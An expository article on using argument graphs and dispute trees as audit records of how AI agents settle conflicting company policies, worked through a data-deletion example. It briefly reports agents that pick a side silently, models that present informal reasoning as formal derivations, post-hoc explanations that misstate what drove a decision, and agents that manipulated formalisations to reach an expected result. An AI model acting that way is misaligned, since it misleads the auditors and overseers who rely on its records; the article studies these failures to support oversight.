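# Argument Graphs as Audit Records of How AI Agents Resolve Conflicting Policies

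## Conflicting policies, argument graphs and the purpose of an audit record

An argument graph is a set of arguments joined by arrows that show which argument attacks which. Computer scientists, who usually call it an argumentation framework, have used such graphs since the 1990s to work out what a reasoner may conclude from contradictory information. The graph can also serve as a record. Suppose an AI agent, meaning a language model that can operate software tools, finds that two company policies require opposite actions. It can store its reasons as an argument graph, and a compliance officer can read the graph later to check what the agent did, although it is less clear how much the officer learns from it.

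Agents already delete files, send messages and issue payments (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, *Auditable Agents*, 2026), so a misread policy has effects outside the conversation. *DRIP-R* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents on a real retail policy spread over several documents, treats ambiguity as inherent in such policies. Most earlier benchmarks of this kind used short policies that researchers wrote in clear language. The real policy scores 11.89 on the Flesch–Kincaid scale, where a higher score means harder reading, and the earlier ones score between 7.94 and 9.55.

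Outright conflict is a harder case than ambiguity because each instruction may be perfectly clear. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three openly available models in 52 scenarios where a legitimate directive from the agent's stored memory conflicted with a legitimate directive from a written procedure. Across 1,383 scored runs, it measured, among other things, how often a model adjudicated silently, meaning that it picked a side without mentioning the conflict. The most basic reason to record these choices is that people cannot review a choice they do not know the agent made.

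### A deletion request with two answers

Requests to delete personal data often produce this kind of conflict. European data protection law gives people a right to deletion, with exceptions, including one for data that another law requires the organisation to keep. In 2025, 32 data protection authorities asked organisations how they handle the right, and 764 replied. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which the national authorities sit, collected the results in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). Some organisations struggled to reconcile deletion with their duties to retain data, and some treated an exception as automatic without looking at the individual case. One organisation applied the longest retention period for any of its activities to all of them. A few authorities also found organisations that kept no record of why they had refused a request.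 The EDPB recommends that organisations write down their legal reasoning.

Now let an agent handle the request. A former customer asks a company to delete their file, and the agent finds three arguments.

Argument A is for deleting the file, because the privacy policy grants former customers deletion on request. Argument B is for keeping it, because it holds recent invoices, which the records policy requires the company to keep. The records policy outranks the privacy policy, so B attacks A, but A does not attack B. Argument C attacks B because the invoices are already in the finance archive, which the records policy accepts in place of the customer file. The agent records all three arguments and deletes the file.

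One of the invoices also failed to reach the archive, a fact the agent never looked up. Call this fact D; it attacks C. If the customer file held the only other copy, the company has destroyed an invoice it had a duty to keep, and the record of the decision doesn't show the problem.

### Dung's framework

The standard theory for evaluating such a graph comes from *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995). It starts from the old saying that the one who has the last word laughs best, and aims to make that idea exact enough for a computer to use.

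Formally, a framework is a pair (AR, attacks), where AR is a set of arguments and attacks is a set of ordered pairs of those arguments. For the agent's own record, AR = {A, B, C} and attacks = {(B, A), (C, B)}. Adding the missing fact puts D into the first set and (D, C) into the second. In ordinary terms, an argument is a reason for doing or believing something, and one argument attacks another if accepting the first is a reason to reject the second. Dung deliberately ignores the content of an argument and considers only which arguments it attacks and which attack it. This makes the theory very general (the same paper applies it to coalitions in game theory and to the matching of marriage partners), but no calculation on the graph can show whether C is true.

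The remaining definitions build on the attack relation:

- A set of arguments *defends* an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, the set contains something that attacks the attacker. C defends A, because C attacks B and B is A's only attacker. The literature also speaks of reinstatement: B knocks A out, and C brings it back.
- A set is *admissible* if no member attacks another member and the set defends all its members. In the agent's record {C} and {A, C} are admissible, and so, trivially, is the empty set. The set {A} is not, since nothing in it answers B.

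Several admissible sets may exist at once, so a reasoner needs a rule, called a semantics, for choosing among them. *Grounded semantics* is the cautious one, accepting only what a reasoner can defend by starting from arguments that nothing attacks. *An introduction to argumentation semantics* (Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, 2011) describes it as the least questionable position and gives a procedure that can be followed by hand. The reasoner first labels "in" every argument that has no attackers, then labels "out" every argument that an "in" argument attacks. Next, it labels "in" any argument whose attackers are all "out", and it repeats the last two steps until no labels change. Any argument still without a label is "undecided".

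The procedure takes two rounds on the agent's record. Nothing attacks C, so C is in and B is out. B was A's only attacker, so A is in. If the missing fact is added to the graph, the procedure has to start from D instead. D is in, which makes C out, B in and A out.

| Argument | Content | Label without D | Label with D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Delete the file, under the privacy policy | in | out |
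| B | Keep the file, because it holds recent invoices | out | in |
| C | The invoices are already in the finance archive | in | out |
| D | One invoice failed to reach the archive | absent | in |

Dung's formulation gives the same result. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. The grounded answer is the set we reach by starting with the empty set and applying F until the result stops changing. Without D, the sequence is ∅, {C}, {A, C}, and it stops there because F({A, C}) is again {A, C}. With D, it is ∅, {D}, {B, D}, where it also stops.

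D does not attack A directly, but adding it reverses every label in the agent's record. Dung discusses an exchange of the same shape, in which two people take turns and the fourth argument overturns the first without attacking it, and calls this effect an indirect attack. Logicians call reasoning nonmonotonic when new information can remove an earlier conclusion. An auditor could therefore find that every label in the three-argument graph is correct for that graph, even though the decision is wrong.

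*Preferred semantics* is less cautious. It accepts an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. In the deletion example, it gives the same results as grounded semantics, {A, C} without D and {B, D} with it. Dung proved that both rules give the same single answer if a graph contains no endless chain of attacks. A loop counts as an endless chain because one can follow it forever, so the two rules can give different answers when a graph contains a loop. The textbook example is the Nixon diamond. Richard Nixon was a Republican, which suggests that he was not a pacifist, and a Quaker, which suggests that he was, and each argument attacks the other. Grounded semantics accepts neither argument, while preferred semantics gives two alternative answers, each accepting one of the arguments, and no way to choose between them.

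If the company's two policies had equal rank, A and B would attack each other, as in the Nixon diamond. C would still settle the matter in favour of deletion if nothing attacked it, but once D removed C, the two policies would be deadlocked. The cautious rule would then leave deletion undecided, which an organisation might sensibly treat as a reason to ask a human. The bolder rule would permit both {A, D} and {B, D}, so an agent could delete the file and point to a valid answer. A reviewer therefore has to know which rule the agent applied and, where that rule left a choice open, why the agent chose as it did.

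### What an audit record is for and who reads it

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes two slightly different definitions of *audit log* in its glossary of security terms: a chronological record of system activities, and a record that provides documentary evidence of specific events. A list of everything an agent did meets the first definition. To serve as evidence about a decision, a record has to let someone else reconstruct and test that decision later.

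Nian and colleagues divide the test into three questions, which are what happened, whether it complied with policy, and who was responsible. They define accountability as the ability to answer the last two, and auditability as the system property that makes answers possible. Checking a record against a policy can yield comply, violate, or undecidable. The result is undecidable when the record lacks a field that the policy depends on, however many other entries it contains. For example, a log might note a database call but omit both the query and the data that came back. The deletion case could easily be undecidable too. If the log shows that the agent consulted the finance archive but not which invoices the archive returned, nobody can determine from the log whether C had any basis.

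The people who read audit records were usually not present when the decision was made. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) describe a typical case in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*. A bank's chatbot steers a customer towards a mortgage that the underwriters later find unsuitable. Months afterwards, the bank's risk and compliance teams have to establish from scattered configuration files and email threads which version of the model was running, with what settings and on whose approval. Regulators also read these records, and Ojewale and colleagues note that Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires automatic logging in high-risk systems so that authorities can verify how those systems operated.

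In financial auditing, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its standard *AS 1215* requires working papers that an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job could understand. The papers must also include any information the auditor identified on significant issues that contradicts the final conclusion. The standard governs human auditors and applies to AI agents only by analogy, but an argument graph fits the second requirement fairly well because it keeps B along with the argument that defeated it. However, the requirement covers only information the auditor identified. The agent never identified D, so a record could omit D and still satisfy the rule.

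A graph also has the advantage of being short. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, observe that tools for monitoring agents now show every event in fine detail but still leave reviewers to work out which events matter for a given conclusion. Early expert systems had a similar problem. They explained themselves by printing the rules they had applied, and Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, describe how these traces failed to convey the system's goals or its strategy for reaching them. They suggest judging an explanation by what its recipient will use it for. The compliance officer in the deletion case has to choose whether to let the decision stand, reverse it if a backup exists, or report a breach. A graph fails as an audit record if it doesn't help the officer make that choice, even if it is easy to read.

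### Four questions for a reviewer

Vassiliades, Bassiliades and Patkos (2021) write in *Argumentation and explainable artificial intelligence* that argumentation can show step by step how an AI system reaches a decision. For someone checking the decision, that claim covers four separate questions, and a graph can pass on one and fail on another.

1. Does the decision follow from the graph? In the deletion case it does, since A comes out "in" on the record that the agent kept. An agent that had recorded D and deleted the file anyway would fail here. Checking means running the labelling procedure and comparing the result with the action, which a program can do, or a person with the help of a dispute tree, a layout in which a proponent answers every attack on one argument.

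2. Does the graph match the policies and the facts, with nothing left out? Here the agent's record fails. Baroni and colleagues divide reasoning by argument into three steps, namely building the graph, deciding which arguments to accept, and drawing conclusions from them. The middle step is the one that theorists understand comparatively well, and D went missing in the first. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) gives a name to a closely related failure, in which an agent breaks a policy because the fact that decides the case is absent from the material in front of it. The finance archive may have been within the agent's reach or not. The three-argument graph would look the same.

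3. Did the graph produce the decision? Čyras, Rago and colleagues (2021), in *Argumentative XAI*, separate systems that actually decide by evaluating arguments from systems that decide in some other way and receive an argumentative explanation afterwards, which may represent the original process completely or only approximately. A language model might delete the file because the privacy policy happened to come last in its instructions, and then compose a respectable graph. The possibility is real enough that *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* swapped the order of the conflicting directives to measure how far the outcome shifted. An explanation is faithful if it reports what in fact produced the decision. An unfaithful graph can still be valid and factually accurate, but it is a poor guide to what the agent will do with the next request.

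4. Can a person find the faults? The agent's record has no blank space where D ought to be. An officer who follows the arrows from C to B to A will find them in order, and may come away more confident in a wrong decision than if there had been no graph at all. To catch the error the officer has to stop at C, ask what would defeat it, and go and count the invoices in the archive. Nothing in Dung's definitions settles whether people do that when someone hands them a graph. Only experiments with human readers can.

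## How policy texts and case facts become arguments and attacks

So far, the arguments in the deletion case were already written. A working agent starts with policy documents and database records, which must be turned into arguments before any labelling can begin. Dung's theory doesn't cover that step, but Modgil and Prakken describe a widely used method for it in *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*. ASPIC+ takes rules, premises and a ranking as input and produces a graph of Dung's kind. The user chooses all these inputs, so the graph can be no better than the translation of the policies and the search for the facts.

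### From clauses to arguments

ASPIC+ distinguishes strict rules, whose conclusions must hold whenever their conditions do, from defeasible rules, which only create a presumption. Most policy clauses are defeasible because they have exceptions, which may be in a different document. Premises are similarly either axioms, which nobody can dispute within the system, or ordinary premises, which later evidence may overturn.

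The deletion case needs four defeasible rules:

- *Privacy rule*: if a former customer asks for deletion, then normally delete the file.
- *Recognition rule*: if a document has the heading "invoice" and a recent date, then normally it is a recent invoice.
- *Retention rule*: if a file holds a recent invoice, then normally do not delete the file.
- *Archive exception*: if the invoices are in the finance archive, then normally the retention rule does not apply to the customer file.

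The agent needs the recognition rule to connect a particular document with the word "invoice" in the records policy. The rule appears in neither policy, and people apply rules like it without writing them down.

A program builds arguments by matching premises to the conditions of rules. Every premise is an argument for itself. If X₁, …, Xₙ are arguments with the conclusions φ₁, …, φₙ, and there is a rule φ₁, …, φₙ ⇒ ψ, then X₁, …, Xₙ ⇒ ψ is an argument for ψ. The conclusion of one rule can meet a condition of the next, so arguments grow into trees with premises at the bottom and a final conclusion at the top. In argument B, the recognition rule leads from the heading and date to "this is a recent invoice", and the retention rule leads from there to "do not delete the file". The first step is itself an argument, and an opponent can attack B there, for instance by showing that the document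 is a cancelled draft.

ASPIC+ puts every finite argument that the rules and premises allow into the graph. So if a program built the graph correctly and an argument is missing, an auditor can conclude that somebody left a rule or a fact out of the inputs.

### Rebutting, undercutting and undermining

A *rebuttal* contradicts a conclusion drawn by a defeasible rule in another argument. Argument A's conclusion is that the agent should delete the file, and argument B's is that it should not, so each rebuts the other.

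An *undercut* is an argument that a rule doesn't apply, which leaves open whether the rule's conclusion holds. In Modgil and Prakken's example, Jan reports having met John in Amsterdam, which is normally a good reason to believe that John was there. If Jan has a motive to lie, the report no longer supports that belief, but John may still have been there. C undercuts B because it gives a reason to think that the retention rule doesn't protect the file, but no reason to delete the file.

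An argument *undermines* another by contradicting one of its ordinary premises. D undermines C by contradicting C's premise that the invoices are in the archive. The attack goes only from D to C if C's premise is an assumption, perhaps based on the log of an export job, while D rests on a direct count of the archive that the company treats as an axiom.

| Argument | Starts from | Rules applied | Conclusion | Attack |
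|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A former customer asked for deletion | Privacy rule | Delete the file | Rebuts B |
| B | Documents in the file have the heading "invoice" and recent dates | Recognition rule, retention rule | Do not delete the file | Rebuts A |
| C | The invoices are in the finance archive | Archive exception | The retention rule does not apply | Undercuts B |
| D | A count of the archive found one invoice missing | None | The invoices are not all in the archive | Undermines C |

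### How a ranking removes one direction of an attack

The table has A and B attacking each other, but the graph in the previous section had an arrow only from B to A because the company ranks the records policy above the privacy policy. ASPIC+ calls a successful attack a *defeat*, and only defeats become arrows in the final graph. X defeats Y if X undercuts Y, or if X rebuts or undermines Y at some point and is not strictly weaker than the part of Y it attacks there. The ranking makes A weaker than B, so A's rebuttal fails and B's succeeds. If the policies had ranked equally, both arrows would have stayed and produced the deadlock described earlier.

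Undercuts succeed regardless of ranking, so C would disable the retention rule even if the archive exception came from the company's least authoritative document. Reviewers have good reason to read exceptions more closely than ordinary rules, because a wrongly translated exception can disable even the strongest rule in the system.

A policy ranking compares rules, but an argument may contain several rules, so the program needs a way to compare whole arguments. Under the *last-link* principle, it compares only the last defeasible rule in each argument. Under the *weakest-link* principle, it considers every uncertain element. Suppose the company trusts the retention rule most, then the privacy rule, then the recognition rule. With the same policies and ranking, the two principles make the arrow between A and B point in opposite directions. By last link, B defeats A because the retention rule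 outranks the privacy rule. By weakest link, in the version that Modgil and Prakken adopt, A defeats B because B depends on the recognition rule, which is the least trusted.

Modgil and Prakken discuss a similar case in which a professor snores in a library. One rule treats snoring as misbehaviour, another denies access to people who misbehave, and a third grants access to professors. They report the view that last link suits legal and other normative rules. The conflict is between the two access rules, so the strength of the rule about snoring shouldn't matter. They find weakest link more plausible for empirical generalisations, because doubt about an early step should also cast doubt on the conclusion. A compliance decision usually involves both an empirical question, such as whether a document is an invoice, and the normative question of which policy prevails.

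### The steps that language models now perform

Argument-based systems remain rare in legal practice. In *Creating an argumentation-based system for fraud detection in law enforcement*, Scheffers attributes this partly to how long it takes to turn experts' knowledge into formal rules. Language models can now do much of that work. In the usual design, the model translates the knowledge into formal rules and a conventional program does the calculation.

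*ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool in which the user describes a fact or rule in plain English. A language model proposes a formal version, a program checks that it is well formed, and the user sees the exact rule before deciding whether to apply it. The program then builds all the arguments and computes their labels under grounded semantics. One built-in example is *Popov v. Hayashi*, a court case about the ownership of a baseball. Its 19 facts, 20 assumptions and 38 rules yield 77 arguments and 24 attacks, so even a single dispute can produce more than a reviewer would want to check by eye. The model may also formalise the same request differently on two runs, for example by reusing an existing term in one and creating a new term in the other.

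*Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) separates reading policies from reading cases. A model writes a logic program from the policy, along with a schema that lists the program's terms. The model that extracts the case facts is given the schema but not the full policy. A solver then computes the permitted outcome or outcomes. This separation should reduce the risk that a model skews the facts towards an expected answer. However, the extraction is limited to facts that fit the schema. If the schema has a term for whether the invoices are in the archive but none for whether any are missing, a fact such as D cannot be recorded.

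*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) uses a model to translate an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents into Cedar, a language for access rules. A program rejects rules that are malformed, empty or contradictory, and a second model judges whether the remaining rules match the meaning of the text. This method treats a contradiction between rules as a defect to repair before use, whereas an argument graph keeps both rules and is used to determine which prevails in each case. The graph therefore suits companies whose policies really conflict. Some other systems also have a language model score the strength of each argument.

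### Errors in translating clauses

Most available measurements come from systems that produce logical formulas rather than argument graphs. They are still relevant because both kinds of system translate sentences into rules.

In *PolicyKG*, Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya (2026) translated a university's policies with Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023. The system extracted 443 rules from 1,663 sentences and correctly classified 86.9% of the rules as obligations, permissions or prohibitions. It did worst on permissions, misclassifying 22 of 75 as obligations. In the deletion case, an error like this could create a conflict that the policies don't contain. If the policy says the company *may* keep old invoices, the company can also delete them, but if the translated rule says it *must* keep them, the program will build an argument against deletion and draw the attack.

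The system turned 351 of the 443 rules (79.2%) into well-formed logical formulas. Kaewsawee and colleagues reviewed the other 92 by hand and found none too complex for the logic; most had long compound sentences or embedded lists. They then tried the classifier on 200 clauses from lease contracts. Its average F1 score across the categories, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 at best, fell from 0.810 to 0.370. The score for permissions was 0.038. Leases often grant permission with the words "shall be entitled to", and the classifier treated "shall" as a sign of an obligation. Stronger models may well avoid this mistake, but a company would still be unwise to rely on someone else's accuracy figure from differently worded documents.

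Differences in vocabulary can also hide conflicts between rules. *XAI-LAW* (2026), which models legal decisions as logic programs, notes that legal rules often use different terms with the same meaning, and it names the level of detail as the main limitation of encodings that language models write. Suppose one rule concludes "erase the customer record" and another concludes "retain the client file". Unless someone encodes these conclusions as opposites, the program finds no contradiction, and the graph contains both arguments without an attack between them.

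Exceptions are harder still. In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent draft scenarios, rules and facts for articles of the GDPR, the European data protection law. Four other agents scored each draft, and 400 samples passed the threshold of 70 out of 100. Six annotators chose 120 of these that seemed clear and sorted them into good and bad cases, and a legal expert reviewed the result. The study identifies kinds of error that survive automated checking, but it gives little evidence of how common they are because the 120 were not a random sample.

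In one case, an employer hires an occupational health provider, which may lawfully process employees' medical data. The employer's personnel department then asks for the underlying details, including anxiety scores and medication. The formal rule applied the medical exception to the whole programme, so it wrongly permitted the employer's use too. The translation had failed to distinguish two organisations with different rights, although its syntax and logic were correct. In another case, the rule made an identity check a condition for having a right to one's data, so people had no right until the check was complete. In law, the check only delays the handover. An agent could make the same mistake with a deletion request by treating an unverified customer as having no right to deletion.

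### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Legal texts leave many assumptions unstated, and a formal rule has to either state them or leave them out. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) relabelled 400 examples, each pairing a passage from a real non-disclosure agreement with a statement. The labels record whether the statement follows from the passage, contradicts it, or neither. Under their strict test, a statement follows only if the passage cannot be true while the statement is false. Of the 109 labels that changed, 71 went from "follows" to "neither", because the original reading depended on an assumption absent from the text. Even with the strict test, two annotators agreed on only 81% of the labels.

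Models also add their own assumptions. The formal version of a clause about returning materials on request included permissions, return duties and survival clauses with no basis in the passage.

Wang and colleagues compared several ways of answering on an enlarged set of 610 examples. In one, the model answered directly from the text. In the others, it translated the text into logical formulas, then either worked out the answer itself or passed the formulas to a solver, a program that computes what follows from them. The table gives the share of correct answers and, in the last column, the share of cases in which the solver code was still unusable after three rounds of repair. Always answering "neither" would have scored 48%.

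| Model | Direct answer | Model's answer from formulas | Solver's answer from formulas | Unusable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% | 23.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% | 28.7% |

Every model scored higher than the solver did on the same model's formulas, but the models often reported that a statement followed or was contradicted when the solver, run on those formulas, returned "neither". The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen, or 28.6% for Qwen without the unusable code. Wang and colleagues call it *scope laundering* when a model reasons informally and presents the result as the outcome of a formal derivation. Such an answer may be correct, but a reviewer cannot reproduce it from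 the formulas on file. An argument graph can avoid this problem because a program can compute the labels in milliseconds without a model.

### Errors in finding the facts

*PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) limits the model's part in a decision to answering small factual questions. The system turns each guideline in a company's playbook into a logical formula and writes a yes-or-no question for each fact in the formula. For example, one rule flags contracts that treat all disclosures as confidential without requiring anyone to mark them. It needs five answers, including whether the definition covers oral disclosures and whether these require written confirmation. The model answers from the contract, quoting its evidence, and a solver applies the formula to the answers.

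They tested the system on 95 guidelines and five non-disclosure agreements, which gave 475 decisions that the company's legal team had verified. With GPT-4.1 as the model, PolicyGuard got 93.4% of them right, but a system that always answered "compliant" would have got 86.5%. The F1 score for violations is more informative. On a scale to 100, PolicyGuard scored 73.7, and the best of four methods that simply prompted the same model scored 42.9. PolicyGuard was also more consistent, with 97% of its decisions staying the same over ten runs. Yet it missed between 4% and 34% of the violations, depending on the contract. The 34% comes from a contract with only five violations, where one or two misses change the rate a lot.

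The GDPR study shows that an agent can list accurate facts that don't answer the question. A company planned to pre-tick a box on its consent screen and make the withdrawal option harder to find. The question was whether the changed screen would be lawful, but the agent listed facts about the existing one. Nguyen and colleagues also saw agents manipulate the formalisation to reach an expected result, for example by extracting no facts so that the rule would evaluate to false. An agent that left D out on purpose would produce the same three-argument graph as an agent that never looked for it.

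### People building a system with and without a model

Human builders also have difficulties. Scheffers gave five researchers in AI and law 75 minutes to build a classifier for reports of online fraud, using a simplified form of ASPIC+. Three worked without a language model and two used ChatGPT, and a group discussion followed. None was an expert in fraud law, and nobody expected them to finish.

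The ChatGPT group started faster and felt less overwhelmed, but the model's rules were too specific to the example cases, and the group eventually went back to the statute. The other group found it hard to see which attacks its rules would create until the members drew the arguments on paper. Its members also disagreed about how many exceptions to write down, and one asked whether a claim without support is false or merely unknown.

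The group without a model finished with 14 rules, some for fraud and some against, and ranked several of them. The ChatGPT group finished with only rules that lead towards a finding of fraud, and did not rank them. These rules cannot contradict one another, so the argument graph would contain no attacks and every report that met the conditions would count as fraud. The study had only two small groups and one chatbot, so it cannot establish that the model caused the difference. Still, it shows that informed people can build a one-sided system even after a lesson on rebuttals.

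### Which faults the finished graph reveals

A reviewer who receives the graph afterwards can find some of these faults more easily than others.

| Fault | Example in the deletion case | How a reviewer could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Misread clause | "May keep" has become "must keep" | Compare the rule with the clause |
| Exception too broad | The archive exception covers invoices, and the rule extends it to contracts | Compare with the clause, with legal knowledge |
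| Wrong fact | The "recent" invoices are twelve years old | Check the database |
| Missing attack | A and B use different words for the same file | Look for opposed conclusions with no arrow between them |
| Missing argument | D is absent | Nothing in the graph to compare |

A reviewer looking for any fault but the last can start from something in the graph. A misread clause is easiest to find if the record links each rule to its source. Kaewsawee and colleagues do this with a dashboard that shows the original passage, the formula and the resulting check side by side. Checking every rule and fact may be tedious, but the reviewer knows when the job is done. A search for missing arguments has no clear end, because any fact in the company's systems or clause in its policies might supply one.

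The way a system handles missing facts can make this problem worse. In the rule system that Nguyen and colleagues used, a fact that is not listed counts as not established. This is reasonable, since no system could list everything that is false, but it means that not checking for a missing invoice has the same effect as checking and finding none missing. ABDA-NL is somewhat more informative, because it marks a key conclusion as "absent" if the current rules and facts cannot derive it either way. The label would help with D only if somebody had already listed "an invoice is missing from the archive" as a key conclusion.

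### Remedies for missing arguments

One remedy is to ask standard questions. Argumentation theorists have catalogued common patterns of reasoning, called argument schemes, and attached critical questions to each. For testimony, one question is whether the witness has a reason to lie, the point that defeated Jan's report. Modgil and Prakken (2018), in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences*, treat schemes as defeasible rules, so a critical question can point directly to a possible attack. C relies on a record that a transfer took place, and an obvious question about such a record is whether everything arrived. A company could require the agent to answer that question before relying on C. This would probably have revealed D, provided the agent counted the invoices instead of consulting the same export log again. The method works only if someone has foreseen the question. PolicyGuard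 has the same limit, since it detects a missing safeguard only if one of its questions covers it.

Reviewers can also look for what would overturn the decision. ABDA-NL lets them suspend an assumption and see which conclusions change. If the officer in the deletion case suspends the premise that the invoices are in the archive, C disappears, B becomes "in" and A becomes "out". This shows the officer that the decision depends on one unverified premise, which they can then check, although it doesn't reveal D. Wang and colleagues propose a related method for future work, in which a solver finds the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change the answer and a lawyer decides whether to accept them. Both methods use only terms already in the system. If a court had ordered the company to preserve the customer's file, but nobody had entered the order or a rule about such orders, neither method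 would reveal it.

A second language model could search more widely for counter-arguments, but the GDPR study gives reason for caution because its bad cases had all passed four verifier agents. Automation may help more by adding rules that people never had time to code. Earlier researchers had written an 88-rule safety policy for agents that handle medical records but hand-coded only 23 of the rules. Mondl and colleagues fed the whole policy to their pipeline and covered more of it. When they replayed recorded runs, the new rules blocked 85 of the 86 ordinary runs in which an agent with the hand-coded safeguards had tried to write data. They didn't measure whether the agents could still do their work, so the rules may have been thorough or too strict.

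Human review of the rules before use catches other faults. In one of PolicyGuard's cases, a question included the condition that information be marked "at the time of disclosure", which the policy did not contain, and reviewers corrected the wording without changing the rest of the rule. In another, every extracted fact was right but the formula combined them too broadly. Malik and colleagues also test each rule on a passage rewritten to violate it, which exposes rules that fail to fire. This test cannot reveal a missing rule. In the deletion case, the company's lawyers could have correctly approved all four rules in advance and the agent would still have deleted the file, because D concerns one customer's invoice.

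## Dispute trees and how to check one

A reviewer can run the labelling procedure on the agent's record to confirm that A is labelled "in", but the procedure produces only a list of labels. A dispute tree presents the same arguments as an imaginary exchange between a proponent, who defends the decision, and an opponent, who raises every objection in the graph. A reader can follow the defence step by step, and a program can check that it has no gaps.

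### The definition

Dung, Kowalski and Toni (2005), in *Dialectic proof procedures for assumption-based, admissible argumentation*, define the tree for a system in which arguments rest on assumptions, but the definition carries over to argument graphs. A dispute tree for an argument X is a tree, possibly an infinite one, that meets four conditions:

1. Every node holds an argument and belongs to either the proponent or the opponent. The root belongs to the proponent and holds X.
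2. A proponent node that holds Y has one opponent child for every argument in the graph that attacks Y.
3. Every opponent node has exactly one child, which belongs to the proponent and holds an argument that attacks the opponent's.
4. There are no other nodes.

The opponent therefore uses every available attack, while the proponent needs only one good reply to each. A branch can end only at a proponent argument that nothing attacks. If the proponent cannot answer an attack, condition 3 fails and there is no dispute tree. Dung and colleagues describe the tree as a winning strategy. The tree leaves out the search that produced it, including any replies the program tried and abandoned.

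A tree can meet all four conditions even though the proponent's case contradicts itself. Suppose that A and B rank equally and attack each other, and that the agent adds an argument for ignoring both policies. A and B both attack this new argument. The proponent can always reply, answering A with B and B with A, but those two arguments cannot both be accepted. Caminada's *Argumentation Semantics as Formal Discussion* uses a graph of this shape to show why the opponent must be able to go back to the proponent's earlier statements.

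In an *admissible* tree, no argument may appear on both sides, which rules this out. Suppose the proponent uses both Y and Z, and Z attacks Y. Condition 2 puts Z below Y as an opponent node, so Z appears on both sides. In an admissible tree, therefore, the proponent's arguments cannot attack one another, and condition 3 ensures that they answer every attack, so they form an admissible set. Dung and colleagues, who state the test in terms of assumptions, also prove the converse, that every argument in an admissible set has an admissible tree.

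A finite tree also shows that the cautious rule accepts the decision. Each branch ends at a proponent argument without attackers, which the labelling procedure marks "in". The opponent argument above it is then "out". Once all the objections to a proponent argument are "out", that argument is "in", and so on up to the root. From root to leaves, the tree therefore repeats the steps of the grounded labelling in reverse order. It needs no separate test for contradictions, because Dung and colleagues prove that a tree without infinite branches is always admissible.

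Programs can apply both tests. *Web-based Argumentation* (2016) describes a program that builds the tree recursively while checking for branches that never end and for nodes whose status changes. *Formal Verification of Debates in Argumentation Theory* (2019) instead translates the conditions for a finite tree into a logical formula. A model checker, a program that tests whether a system satisfies a formula, then determines whether the proponent has a winning strategy.

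### The tree for the deletion request

The agent's three-argument record gives a tree with a single branch:

```
Proponent    A  Delete the file, under the privacy policy
  Opponent     B  Keep the file, because it holds recent invoices
    Proponent    C  The invoices are already in the finance archive
```

The tree is finite, so the grounded rule accepts deletion, in agreement with the labels. Adding the missing fact extends the branch by one node:

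```
Proponent    A  Delete the file, under the privacy policy
  Opponent     B  Keep the file, because it holds recent invoices
    Proponent    C  The invoices are already in the finance archive
      Opponent     D  One invoice failed to reach the archive
                      (no reply)
```

Nothing attacks D, and the proponent has no other answer to B, so deletion no longer has a dispute tree. Keeping the file now has one, in which the proponent opens with B, the opponent objects with C and the proponent replies with D.

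A reviewer who has only the tree can confirm that every objection in it has an answer, but needs the graph to confirm that no objection is missing. To do that, the reviewer must compare each proponent node with the full list of arguments that attack it. This comparison matters because, as Dung and Thang explain in *A Unified Framework for Representation and Development of Dialectical Proof Procedures*, the opponent's moves determine whether a dispute is sound, and the proponent's moves determine whether it is complete. A program that overlooks an objection may produce a defence for a bad decision, while one that overlooks a possible reply by the proponent may fail to find a defence for a good one.

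The proponent nodes at the ends of branches deserve the most attention, because the whole defence depends on them and nothing in the tree tests them. In an example from *A tutorial on assumption-based argumentation*, someone out walking wants to grab a piece of lasagna before their friends do. The objection is that this person probably has dirty hands and no fork, and the reply is that there may be a fork. With only these three arguments, every standard semantics accepts taking the lasagna, even though the fork is only a possibility. Similarly, C would have the same position in the agent's tree whether it came from counting the invoices or from a guess.

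### What a node leaves out

Each node in these trees holds a whole argument. *Dialogue-based Explanations for Logical Reasoning using Structured Argumentation* (2025) criticises this kind of tree for ignoring each argument's internal structure, so readers cannot follow the individual inferences. The criticism applies to B, where one node covers both the rule for recognising an invoice and the rule for retaining it. A reviewer who sees only "keep the file, because it holds recent invoices" has no reason to ask whether one of the documents is a cancelled draft.

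Schulz and Toni (2014), in *Justifying Answer Sets using Argumentation*, avoid the problem by making each node a complete argument, with its own tree of rules and premises. They developed these *attack trees* for logic programs whose output gives no reasons. In their example, a doctor plans laser surgery for a short-sighted patient, but the decision system recommends an implanted lens. The doctor needs to know why the system chose the lens and why it did not choose surgery. The arguments in an attack tree list the facts they use as well as the assumptions, whereas the usual version lists only assumptions. This makes attack trees more useful for an audit, since a wrong fact can do as much damage as a wrong assumption.

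Dung and colleagues also describe a *concrete* dispute tree, which shows how each argument is built as well as the attacks between arguments. The program works backwards from a conclusion to the conditions that would establish it, so the opponent can start an objection before checking whether the facts support it. Some objections then fail without a counterattack because no rule or fact supplies a condition they need.

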